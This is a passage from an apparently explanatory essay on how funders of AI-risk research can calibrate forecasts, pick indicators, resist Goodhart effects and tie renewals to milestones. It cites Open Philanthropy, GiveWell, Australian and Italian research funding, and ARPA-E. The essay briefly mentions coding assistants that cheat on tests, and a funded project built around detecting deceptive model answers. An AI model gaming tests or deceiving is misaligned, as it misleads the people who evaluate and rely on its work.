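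Only 2% of the predictions described something bad happening, so the record also can't show whether staff underestimate bad outcomes. It provides little evidence about forecasts long enough to matter for impact, because only 13% looked four or more years ahead. Accuracy did not fall with the length of the forecast, but Prieto suspects that staff only made long-range predictions when the question looked manageable. Muehlhauser looked for older collections of forecasts covering ten years or more and found little to learn from them, because forecasters had mostly left out probabilities or used vague words such as "reliable".

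The score may also depend on how the forecasts were used. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy's forecasts did not directly influence its funding decisions. That weakens the incentive to inflate the forecasts, but also the incentive to spend time on them. A reader of the forum post still suspected some inflation, since a grantmaker who wants to persuade others of an idea may write 90%.

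Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a newer tally. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make such predictions. It closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026 but still makes some forecasting grants from other funds.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports results for 198 of the 660 forecasts that its researchers made between 2021 and 2023. This second, smaller record shows the same mild overconfidence. For example, events that researchers had put at 17% on average happened 25% of the time. GiveWell also found that its staff and grantees were often too optimistic about timelines, which matters for any indicator with a deadline. When a grantee misses a date, the funder should record when the event finally happened, because passing a test in month fifteen instead of month twelve is different from failing it.

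A small funder will need a long time to learn even this much about its forecasting. If its forecasts are always 10 points away from the true probabilities, on questions with roughly even odds, it still has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions. By MacKay's calculation, it takes 400 questions to bring that chance down to 2%. The funder should also sort its forecasts into only two or three broad groups when it measures calibration. With 40 forecasts spread evenly over ten groups, a perfectly calibrated funder would measure a calibration error of about 0.04 by chance, ten times Open Philanthropy's.

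### Good forecasts of the wrong thing

A funder can forecast its indicators perfectly and still not know whether its grants had any impact. In the detector plan, scoring tests the estimated 14% chance that a developer would confirm running the detector, but not the estimated 10% chance that this would lead to lower risk. In the CAST trial, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats as predicted, but more patients died on them than on placebo.

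The Brier score also weights every forecast equally. A funder can improve its average by adding ten easy questions about hiring, which dilute a bad miss on the question that mattered. Prieto's slides make this point, and note that an event's probability is unrelated to its importance. A funder can reduce this problem by keeping separate scores for outputs, uptake and outcomes.

Some forecasts are partly circular. One of Open Philanthropy's published examples gives an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" the grant. The people making that forecast have a large say in whether it comes true, and it counts as correct even if they renew for poor reasons. Another example gives a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusts will think the work "very good" after two years. This is better if the expert judges the work independently, but the funder chose the expert and may have the same blind spots.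 GiveWell also made forecasts about its own work, including a 60% chance that its best estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. It then had too little new data to update the estimate in time.

A funder can use forecasts of its own renewal decisions to set the length of a grant. If it is 95% sure it will renew in month twenty, whatever the reports contain, it could give a longer grant now and spare the researchers a round of paperwork. It should leave these forecasts out of its average score, because they measure how predictable its own decisions are rather than how well it understands the grantee.

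The chance of success without the grant is hard to score for a different reason. Once the funder has paid, it sees only what happens with the money. In the detector plan, it can score the 45% chance of passing the independent test with funding, but not the 5% chance of passing without it. The funder can partly fill this gap by scoring the no-grant forecasts for the rejected applicants it follows up. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* points out another problem. A forecaster asked how likely a project is to succeed if a donor funds it may raise the estimate partly because donors tend to fund good projects, which credits the money with quality the project already had.

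Wu and Dworkin describe a pilot that tries to score impact as well. Reviewers forecast the chance of each outcome and its scientific and social impact, on a scale where each extra point doubles the impact, so an 8 means eight times the impact of a 5. After the project ends, an expert panel rates the actual impact, which can be compared with the reviewers' forecasts. AI-risk funders could copy the method for scientific impact, but the panel would still be guessing about the effect on risk.

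### How one indicator changes the odds

The scores help a funder decide how far to trust its probabilities. The probabilities then tell it how much to change its mind about a grant when an indicator appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one grant in ten is a hit, and that outside groups use a team's work within two years in 60% of hits and 20% of failures. Out of 100 grants:

| | Hits | Failures | Chance of a hit |
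|---|---|---|---|
| Outside groups use the work | 6 | 18 | 6 in 24, or 25% |
| Nobody uses it | 4 | 72 | 4 in 76, or about 5% |
| All grants | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The chance of a hit rises from 10% to 25% if the indicator appears and falls to about 5% if it doesn't. The indicator is useful, but three out of four grants that show it still fail, because failures outnumber hits nine to one overall.

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is how much more often the indicator appears among hits than among failures, here 60% / 20% = 3. The funder multiplies it by the odds:

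odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If the indicator is present, multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. If it is missing, the ratio is 40% / 80% = 0.5, and the odds become 0.5 to 9, or about 5%.

If 90% of hits produce a paper but so do 90% of failures, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a paper is no evidence that a grant will be a hit. Funders tend to remember what their successes had in common, so they usually have a better estimate of the 60% figure for hits than of the 20% figure for failures. The figure for failures strongly affects the forecast. If only 10% of failures show the indicator, the ratio is 6 and the chance of a hit rises to 40%. If 30% do, the ratio is 2 and the chance rises to only 18%. A funder can improve its estimate by checking how many of the old grants it considers failures showed the indicator.

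The 10% starting figure matters just as much. With the same indicator, a funder whose grants are hits 5% of the time should update to 14%, and one with a 20% hit rate should update to 43%.

A funder that renewed only the grants with outside use would renew 24 of the 100 and end four of the ten hits. If the money saved would go to new applicants with a 10% chance of being hits, then on these numbers alone it makes sense to move it from grants without outside use, which have a 5% chance. But the funder should be reluctant to end a grant for lack of outside use if doing so would break up a good team, or if experts who read the work think it is unusual and strong.

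The possible updated estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must also average to the original estimate. Here there was a 24% chance of ending at 25% and a 76% chance of ending at about 5%, which averages to the original 10%. If a funder's opinion of its grants rises on average after it reads their reports, the funder was too pessimistic at the start or is reading the reports too generously.

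### Several indicators at once

Suppose the funder has a second indicator, citations from unconnected groups, that also appears in 60% of hits and 20% of failures. If the two indicators were independent among hits and among failures, the funder could multiply the odds by 3 twice. For a grant with both, the odds of being a hit would rise from 1:9 to 9:9, a 50% chance.

Groups that use a team's work also tend to cite it, so the funder has to ask how often citations appear among grants that already have outside use. Suppose they appear for 80% of the hits and 60% of the failures. Citations then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.33 and raise the chance of a hit from 25% to 31%. A funder that assumed the two indicators were independent would put the chance at 50%, and might triple the grant because it had counted mostly the same evidence twice.

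When one event requires another, the earlier one may add no information once the later one is confirmed. A developer can't run the detector unless the team has built it, so once the developer confirms using it, the funder learns nothing more from the existence of the code. Wu and Dworkin note that research milestones are usually designed to build on one another like this. A second indicator adds most when it could have gone the other way even given the first, for example when a tester uses secret questions to check a method that is already popular.

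### What a missed target tells the funder

Indicators differ in whether their presence or their absence is more informative. The following table uses the same 10% starting chance and invented numbers.

| Indicator | Seen in hits | Seen in failures | Chance of a hit if seen | Chance of a hit if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside groups use the work | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| A developer delays a release because of the work | 10% | 1% | 53% | 9% |
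| The team publishes anything at all | 98% | 90% | 11% | 2% |

In this example, nine out of ten hits never delay a release within the grant period, so a grant that doesn't delay one is still about as likely to be a hit as before. A funder that treats the miss as a failure punishes the team for naming an ambitious target. By contrast, nearly every team publishes something, so the funder learns little when a team publishes but should worry when one doesn't, unless the team had agreed to keep its results confidential.

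### How many grants before a hit rate means anything

A funder may want to know whether its whole strategy works, for instance whether more than one grant in ten is a hit. If the true hit rate is 10%, a funder that makes 20 grants has a 12% chance of seeing no hits. That chance falls below 5% only once it has made 29 grants. If two of 20 grants are hits, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 32%, so the strategy could be very poor or excellent.

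Comparing two funding strategies by their hit rates takes many grants. If one has a hit rate of 10% and the other 20%, the funder needs about 200 grants under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A funder that makes 20 grants a year would need 20 years to make that many, and it would still have to recognise the hits.

Counting early indicators, rather than waiting years to recognise hits, makes the problem worse. In the example above, 24% of grants show outside use when the hit rate is 10%. If the hit rate doubles to 20%, that share rises only to 28%, because most grants that show outside use are failures at both hit rates. Telling 28% from 24% reliably would take about 1,900 grants of each kind.

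Forecasts accumulate faster. Twenty grants with four forecasts each give 80 results, so a funder can learn something about its calibration within a few rounds. However, forecasts about the same grant tend to succeed or fail together, so the 80 results provide less information than 80 independent ones would. To compare hit rates, funders would have to pool their records. Ten funders with 40 closed grants each would have the 400 needed to compare two strategies, provided that they agreed on what counts as a hit and that each included its failed grants.

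## What happens when grantees know what is measured

In the last section's worked example, outside groups used the work of 60% of hits and 20% of failures. Suppose those shares came from old grants, made when nobody's renewal depended on outside use. Once teams learn that their jobs depend on outside use, they will look for users, and weak teams have the most reason to do so.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* is now better known in a shorter version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The related Campbell's law adds that relying on a number for decisions also distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

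### Four ways an indicator can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and only one of them requires anyone to game the system.

*Regressional* failure comes from luck. No indicator tracks impact perfectly, so a funder that picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors. Manheim and Garrabrant write the indicator as M = G + noise, where G is the goal. Suppose that impact averages 50 points, and that impact and noise each have a standard deviation of 10. For a team that scores 80, the best guess of its impact is

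50 + 10² / (10² + 10²) × (80 − 50) = 65 points.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form to correct for, because a funder can apply the discount in advance. The discount doesn't change the ranking if every score is equally noisy. But a team with a long record has a less noisy score, so its discount should be smaller. If the discount is only 5 points, a score of 75 implies an impact of 70, and the team should rank above the newcomer with 80.

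That arithmetic assumes normally distributed errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also analyzes errors that follow a power law, where extreme values are much more common. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the top scorers, a higher score goes with a lower true value. This should worry funders looking for hits, who rely on extreme scores to find them. A paper can collect thousands of citations because its topic is fashionable or because many people think it is wrong. Nobody knows whether extreme errors outnumber extreme impacts in AI-risk research, but a funder can at least find out what produced an unusually high score before tripling a grant.

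*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range does not hold outside it. Among detectors that catch between 60% and 90% of planted deceptive answers, a higher score probably means a better detector. A detector that catches 99.9% may be relying on a flaw in the test, such as planted lies that are longer than the honest answers.

In *causal* failure, the funder makes an indicator less informative by acting on it directly. Suppose developers mostly install code from careful teams. The funder hires an engineer to package every grantee's code neatly, and installations double. The research is no better, and installations no longer show which teams are careful. Nobody has cheated, and the funder may have perfectly understood how installations used to relate to careful work. The doctors in the CAST trial made a similar mistake when they suppressed patients' extra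 heartbeats without repairing the underlying heart damage.

*Adversarial* failure involves someone whose aims differ from the funder's. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A team whose detector fails on new models could ask a former colleague at an AI developer to run it once and confirm in writing that they ran it. Gaming can also start before a grant is made, when a group seeking money for its existing research learns which words the funder likes and writes its proposal around them.

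### Why a strong reward can backfire

Even honest grantees respond to what a funder rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some would cheat, as a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

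A small version of their model fits the detector grant. The two researchers have 440 working days a year between them, and they like their work enough to fill those days without a bonus. The funder would like them to spend 300 days understanding why models deceive and 140 days helping developers adopt the detector. The researchers don't mind how they divide their time, so they agree. The funder can count adoption but can't see understanding, and the project is worthless without any understanding.

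Now the funder adds a bonus, b, for each day's worth of adoption. Moving a day from understanding to adoption earns the team b and takes no extra effort, because both kinds of work are equally tiring. Any bonus, however small, will therefore lead the researchers to spend every day on adoption, which makes the project worthless. The best contract sets b at zero and pays a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this holds even for a worker who doesn't mind financial risk. They use it to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. The owner can't measure care or helpful advice, and would get less of both with such a bonus.

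Most researchers care which task they do, so a small bonus would not shift all of their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for cases in between, with one measurable task and one that nobody can measure:

best reward = (B₁ − B₂ × d) / (1 + r × σ² × k)

B₁ is the value to the funder of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The displacement, d, is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and k is how quickly extra effort becomes harder. Because σ² is in the denominator, the reward should be weaker when the measure is noisier.

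Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an extra day on adoption is worth $1,000 and an extra day on understanding is worth $1,500. If each adoption day displaces half a day of understanding, the formula's numerator is $250, so the reward should be a quarter of what it would be with no displacement. If it displaces 0.8 of a day, the numerator is −$200, and the funder shouldn't reward adoption at all. Displacement (d) can also be negative. Researchers who test the detector on unfamiliar models learn where their ideas fail, so pursuing that indicator helps the unmeasured work. If a day of testing is worth $1,000 and prompts an extra 0.2 days of understanding, the numerator rises to $1,300. A funder should therefore prefer indicators that a good team would want to pursue anyway.

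A grant doesn't pay by the day, but a renewal that decides whether two people keep their jobs is a strong reward. The model also assumes only one kind of worker, whereas funders use indicators partly to find out which teams are good. A fixed grant protects a strong team's unmeasured work, but it also pays a weak team for another two years.

### Australia: paying by the paper

National research systems have applied such rewards to thousands of scientists. From 1995, Australia distributed part of its university research money by a formula that included the number of publications. An article in *Nature* earned a university the same amount as one in an obscure journal, and a book counted as five publication units. Publications counted for only 10% to 12.5% of the main scheme, but each unit was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002.

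Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index, a large database, into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles. She then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group.

| Journals, by citation rate | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
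|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Butler then looked for other explanations. Australia's hospitals, government research agencies and national science organisation were not subject to the formula, and their output showed no turning point at that time. Universities created in the reforms of the late 1980s accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. The pattern also appeared in nearly every field, although growth was more even in the physical sciences, with a 42% rise in the top quarter.

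This is good evidence that the formula increased the number of papers. Whether it harmed their quality is disputed. An earlier article by Butler, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 rich countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. But publications entered the formula only in 1995, so the formula can have caused at most the later part of the decline, when Australia fell further behind the ninth-placed country.

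Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated Butler's analysis over a longer period and came to the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia had increased both its share of papers and their quality, and that a reconstruction of Butler's data gave little support for a decline. They argue that any effect of output-based funding on quality was positive. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, commented on how the two sides could differ so much.

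In 2005, Norway introduced a scheme that gives more credit to better publications. *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016) compared it with Australia's scheme and favoured Norway's. A reply, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017), argued that the 2016 paper's own evidence contradicts this conclusion.

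Both sides agree that Australian universities published more, though they disagree about quality. Whichever side is right, a funder cannot interpret paper counts from different years in the same way, because 500 papers from one university was less unusual in 2000 than in 1990.

### Italy: citing oneself

Italy's 2010 university reform required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to first obtain a national qualification. In the hard sciences, candidates had to reach thresholds on up to three indicators. Two of these were based on citations, and self-citations counted. A candidate who was ten citations short could easily make up the difference by citing two of her earlier papers in each of her next five.

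Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, compared the "inwardness" of the G10, a group of large rich countries, from 2000 to 2016. A country's inwardness is the share of citations to its papers that come from its own researchers. Italy's inwardness rose after the reform until it was the highest in the group, both overall and in most fields. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (2023) found that Italy was the only G10 country with an anomalous trend, which began around 2010.

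Inwardness includes citations between Italians who have never met, so it can't show who was gaming. Studies of individual researchers come closer to doing so. The preprint of *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019) describes a study of four research areas in which scientists who needed to reach the thresholds cited themselves significantly more after 2010. Another study found an unusual peak in self-citation among Italian engineers in 2013, the year of the second qualification round.

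In *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) found no significant problem with self-citation among the roughly 2,000 Italians on a list of the world's 100,000 most-cited scientists. They credited the evaluations with improving Italian research. But scientists on that list had the least need for extra citations, so it is a poor place to look for gaming. D'Antuono and Ciavarella noticed a small deviation towards the bottom of the list. They also recommended that evaluators exclude self-citations because of the noise young researchers introduce.

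*The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (2021) points out that self-citation may also rise because researchers have become more careful to credit earlier work of theirs that deserved it. Their motive matters for judging the researchers, but much less for interpreting the citation count, which rises either way without any improvement in the research.

According to *The practice of self-citations* (2019), the thresholds counted citations by a candidate's co-authors as well as self-citations. An AI-safety funder would be doing something similar if it counted citations by a team's close collaborators.

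### What AI-safety grantees might do

Nobody appears to have studied how AI-safety grantees respond to knowing what is measured. The documented cases concern flattering reports, such as the 20 policy recommendations sent to Lewars's client and the career changes that 80,000 Hours overvalued, apparently in good faith. Neither shows a grantee changing its work to suit a measure.

Grantees that report only their successes can badly mislead a funder. A group that pursues eight unrelated targets, each with a 20% chance of success, has an 83% chance of reaching at least one. Most such groups will therefore have a success to report, whether or not they did as well as expected.

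The rest of this section is plausible but undocumented. The most harmful effect may be that teams gradually change what they study. A team that needs a developer's confirmation by month eighteen will choose problems that developers already want solved, such as coding assistants that cheat on tests, over building an evaluation that could force a company to withhold a model. The researchers may not notice the change, because each choice looks like listening to the people who will use the work. Adoption then rises, but more of the money pays for work that companies would have done themselves. A funder can look for this by asking which projects the team considered and dropped, and why.

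Splitting one result into several papers is easy too. A grantee could write one paper on the detector's method, another on the test questions and a third on a second model. Given the Australian evidence, some researchers would probably do this if a funder counted papers, though Butler's figures don't separate split papers from weak ones.

Citations in policy documents may be the easiest indicator for grantees to inflate. A grantee can send its memo to a friend at a think tank who is writing a report, or submit evidence to an official inquiry that lists every submission it receives. A database search could return both the report and the inquiry's list as policy citations, which is another reason to read the sentence around each citation.

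### The example, once failures learn the indicator

Suppose that in the earlier example, where ten grants in 100 are hits, the grantees whose projects fail learn to show outside use 50% of the time instead of 20%. They do this by asking friends to use their work or by choosing work that is easy to adopt.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hits with outside use | 6 | 6 |
| Failures with outside use | 18 | 45 |
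| Chance of a hit if the indicator appears | 25% | 12% |
| Chance of a hit if it is missing | 5% | 8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.2 |

A funder that renews every grant with outside use now renews 51 grants instead of 24. At $600,000 each, it pays $30.6 million instead of $14.4 million to keep the same six hits. If it can afford only 24 renewals and picks among the 51 at random, it keeps about three hits. A funder that doesn't know about the change will still believe that each of these grants has a 25% chance of being a hit.

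The jump in the share of grants with outside use, from 24% to 51%, is a warning sign for the funder. Better grants could also raise that share, but if hits and failures still led to outside use at their old rates, 78 grants in 100 would have to be hits to reach 51%. If the funder finds that hard to believe, it should conclude that the indicator has changed.

### Defences and what they cost

A funder can make faking harder by adding indicators. In the example, suppose the funder adds an independent test that 60% of hits and 20% of failures pass, and that failures can't learn to pass more often. A grant that has outside use and passes the test has a 29% chance of being a hit, compared with 12% when the funder looks only at outside use. But a second indicator adds nothing if the same trick works on both. A friend who agrees to run the detector will probably also agree to cite it. Manheim and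 Garrabrant note that using several metrics leads to similar dynamics, so adding indicators slows the problem without removing it. Each added indicator also takes up the grantee's time. The University of Central Queensland complained to an Australian government review that compiling and checking its publications cost more than the publications earned.

A funder can also look for signs that are hard to fake, such as a delayed release, particularly when someone other than the grantee bears the expense. But these signs are rare and come late. A funder that waits for them will miss most of its good grants and favour teams whose work companies happen to like.

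Random audits check work that no indicator measures. The funder picks one grant in five by lottery and pays an expert for ten days to rerun the code, read the abandoned experiments and phone the people reported to have used the work. At $150 an hour, each audit costs $12,000. Spread over the whole portfolio, that is $2,400 per grant, or 0.4% of a $600,000 renewal.

Auditing one grant in five may not be enough to deter anyone. Suppose a weak team has a 20% chance of renewal if it is honest and an 80% chance if it fakes a developer's confirmation and isn't caught. If audits detect four fakes in five, a team that fakes has a 16% chance of being caught, so its chance of renewal is still 67%. The team gains by faking because it would probably have lost the grant anyway. The funder could audit every grant, at five times the cost, or increase the penalty, for example by telling other funders. That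 is severe in a small field, so the team would need a fair chance to respond. Honest teams also lose several days to each audit and may resent the suspicion.

Even if they deter nobody, random audits show how common the problem is. If 20 random audits find five cases where the outside use was empty, the true share is probably between 9% and 49%. The funder can use this rough estimate to correct its likelihood ratio. Auditing only grants that already look suspicious catches more fakes per dollar but can't provide this estimate.

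The detector plan already includes outside verification by a tester whom the funder chooses and who uses secret questions. The tester has to write new questions for each round, because a team that sees its score after every attempt can gradually fit its detector to the old ones. Finding a tester who is both competent and unconnected is harder. Many of the people able to test a deception detector will have worked with its developers or hope to, and a tester who wants more work from the funder may be reluctant to fail a grantee the funder favours.

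Replacing the indicators every few rounds would make them harder for grantees to aim at, but it would also keep the funder from learning how well any of them work. It takes years to find out how often successful and failed grants show an indicator, and each replacement restarts the count.

### Should the indicators be secret?

Keeping the measures secret stops teams from aiming at them and removes the pull towards easily measured work that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. But secrecy mainly helps with problems that grantees cause. A lucky team still looks better than it is, a detector's 99.9% score may still come from a flaw in the test, and a funder that packages everyone's code still ruins its own measure.

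A funder that keeps its measures secret also can't use them to encourage the work it wants. From 1989 Spain paid researchers a salary bonus for publishing in well-ranked journals. According to Butler, output rose well above its long-term trend and the scheme achieved its stated aims. The researchers could respond because they knew what the government wanted. If a funder wants its grantees to test detectors on unfamiliar models, the simplest way to get them to do it is to tell them.

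Secret criteria are also unlikely to stay secret from everyone. After two rounds of renewals, people who know the grant officers will have worked out what counts, but a newcomer in another country will not. Secrecy also makes the funder harder to hold to account, because if nobody saw the criteria beforehand, it can adjust them afterwards to save a grantee it likes. The main protection against selective reporting is to agree on the indicators in writing with the grantee before the first payment, and a funder can't do that if it hides them.

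The better compromise is to publish the criteria and hide the details of the check. The grantee knows that a tester will run its code on two recent models and what score it needs, but not the test questions. It also knows that the funder may audit any claim in its report, but not which one. Exams work the same way, and few students think them unfair.

### Loosening the link between score and money

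Grantees gain less from trying to raise a score when a small change in it can't decide a renewal. The funder can use the indicators to choose which grants to examine closely, then decide on renewal after reading the work and speaking to its users.

Judgement has drawbacks too. Grant officers can be swayed by friendship and fashion, they have blind spots, and a confident speaker may do better in a conversation than a shy researcher with stronger results. With indicators, an unpopular team can defend itself by pointing to a target it met. A looser link between indicators and funding therefore makes more sense for exploratory research, where the indicators are poor, than for work that the funder can measure well.

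In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and tie pay more closely to results in the first. A funder could likewise give one grant for maintaining software that detects deception by AI models, with strict targets for working releases, and another for studying why models deceive, with a fixed sum for three years. Splitting the work is hard in a team of two, where the person who fixes the code often also notices what is wrong with the theory of why models deceive.

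### The funder's own incentives

Grant officers respond to rewards as well. A manager can see how many of an officer's grants met their targets, but not the unusual project the officer turned down. The officer can raise her success rate by backing established groups, agreeing to easy targets and reading ambiguous results generously. The grantee also wants easy targets, so neither side has a reason to object to them.

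A manager who compares grant officers only by the successes they report can promote the wrong one. FutureSearch forecast that full funding would raise the Tarbell Center's chance of success from 78% to 81%, and GPAI Policy Lab's from 11% to 27%. An officer with 20 grants like the Tarbell Center's could expect to report about 16 successes, but the funding would have caused fewer than one of them. An officer with 20 grants like GPAI Policy Lab's could expect to report about five, of which the funding would have caused about three.

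People who do well on a measure also tend to defend it. In 1999 an Australian government paper concluded that counting publications had probably encouraged quantity at the expense of quality, and proposed ending the count. The committee representing the 36 universities that received the money argued for keeping it. More than half of those universities earned more than the nominal 10% of their main research grant through publications, and one earned over 40%. The government dropped the proposal. In Italy, members of the committees that award the professors' qualification have to pass citation thresholds themselves, so the people best placed to criticise the thresholds have done well by them.

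A funder can judge its officers by the estimated gain from each grant instead of by their success rate, although someone other than the officer should estimate the chance of success without the grant. It can require officers to record every target they drop or reword, with the date. It can also have a colleague re-score five of each officer's closed grants every year, but colleagues who know they are scoring each other's grants will find it harder to disagree. An outsider would find it easier and could do the job in about two days a year, provided that someone other than the officers chooses and pays that person.

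## Tying renewal to milestones

A milestone is a result with a date that the funder and the grantee agree on in advance. They also have to agree on what happens to the money if the team reaches or misses it. In the detector grant, the independent test falls in month twelve and the renewal decision in month twenty. If the researchers expect a failed test to end their funding, they will probably choose a safer method at the start than if they expect to discuss with the funder why it failed.

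### Ways to connect results and money

Under *payment on delivery*, the funder pays only once the result exists, so it loses no money if the project fails. But two researchers can't go a year without salaries, so only organisations with savings can accept these terms, and they would also want compensation for the risk. A team that spends $300,000 by month twelve and has a 45% chance of passing the test needs a payment of about $667,000 to break even on average. This design suits a product that both sides can describe exactly, such as a set of test questions.

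With *go/no-go stages*, the funder pays for one stage at a time, and missing a go/no-go milestone can end the project. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has moved towards and away from this design several times. According to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), it relied on broad calls for ideas and on picking the right people in the 1960s and 1990s, but emphasised go/no-go reviews under its directors George Heilmeier (1975–77) and Tony Tether (2001–08). Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money that went to academic researchers fell by half. He also steered the agency towards military applications, so the milestones may not have caused the fall.

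A funder can also give small sums to many projects at first, then larger sums to a few of them. *Real Options Approach to SBIR Program* (2021) analyses this pattern. Economists call the early payment a *real option* because it gives the funder the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later.

In a *review with discretion*, staff check progress against milestones but decide for themselves what to do when a team misses one. ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, works this way. In a *long grant with a late review*, the funder leaves the team alone for around five years and then judges the team's best work, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does.

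A funder can add a *tapered exit* to any of these designs by continuing to pay for a while after it decides to end its support. Howard Hughes scientists who lose their appointment receive two more years of funding, so they can look for other funders without closing their laboratories.

### How ARPA-E manages its projects

ARPA-E has let outside analysts study its internal project records, which few research funders have done. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed them for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The average award was $2.3 million, and projects initially ran for six months to four years. Before work began, each team negotiated its milestones with a program director, a technical expert hired for about three years. The team then reported every quarter, and the director rated the project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could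 recover, and red if it had missed go/no-go milestones and might not recover.

Directors gave a green rating in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. The ratings tended to persist from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

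Red ratings were a bad sign, but projects often recovered from them. If only the current rating affected the next one, a red-rated project would have a 26% chance of being red a year later, a 46% chance of being yellow and a 28% chance of being green. These figures somewhat overstate the chances of improvement, because the projects that ARPA-E ended have no later ratings.

A project can also recover because its target changed. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had such changes at least once a year on average. The true share is higher, because the database did not reliably record changes to an existing milestone's date or technical target. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why, and could lower the target, postpone it or drop it. The director could also make later milestones harder if a team met one easily. A move from red to yellow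 may therefore reflect better research, an easier target or both.

ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. All but three of those 25 were rated red in their last quarter. Of all projects, 39% had at least one red quarter, which would be about 170 of the 440, so the agency ended roughly one in eight of the projects that ever went red. It had no rule for ending a project after, say, two red quarters in a row, and some projects ran to the end despite having several in a row. The National Academies' committee defended the lack of such a rule with the example of a lead researcher who falls ill or has a family emergency.

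Discretion makes a project depend on the judgement of one person, who may leave. The program director changed at least once on 70% of the projects, but the committee found no link between such a change and early termination or a project's final rating. This should reassure a small funder whose grant officers leave.

ARPA-E's close management mostly gave projects more money and time, on average $0.2 million and half a year. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance, so extensions may often have been a response to missed dates.

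They also found that projects whose budget or timeline ARPA-E had cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. The staff may have correctly picked out the failing projects. Or the cuts themselves may have reduced output, because a team that plans for three years and gets two can be left with half-finished experiments that it would have completed had it planned for two. Goldstein and Kearney favour active management for funders that take large risks at the outset, but ARPA-E had no control group of projects that it did not actively manage.

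A funder that can stop a project later can take more risk in choosing which projects to start. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, looked at 165 completed ARPA-E projects. ARPA-E would not have chosen 55% of them if it had ranked proposals by outside reviewers' average scores. These projects were about as likely as the others to lead to a paper, a patent application or business interest. Projects that would have been rejected in a ranking by lowest reviewer score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, but most of the other comparisons showed no significant difference.

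So the risky choices did little harm to ARPA-E's short-term results. It is unknown whether they were worthwhile, because the data cover only the agency's first six years and don't include what the rejected applicants went on to do. Goldstein and Kearney treat papers and patents as early signs of progress towards a change in the US energy system that will take decades, so ARPA-E is in much the same position as a funder of AI-risk research. UMass Amherst's *New research shows success from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA-E)* reports that startups funded by ARPA-E in 2010 patented at twice the rate of similar firms, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the milestones from that of the money or the choice of firms.

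ARPA-E also works on problems that suit milestones. It set up an energy storage programme around a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, which engineers can compare with a team's results. *Funding Breakthrough Research* argues that the approach needs a mission with measurable goals and sub-goals, and gives "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain" as an example of a poor fit. In AI safety, the detector's test has a measurable target, but a project on why models deceive has no obvious equivalent.

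### The case for tolerating early failure

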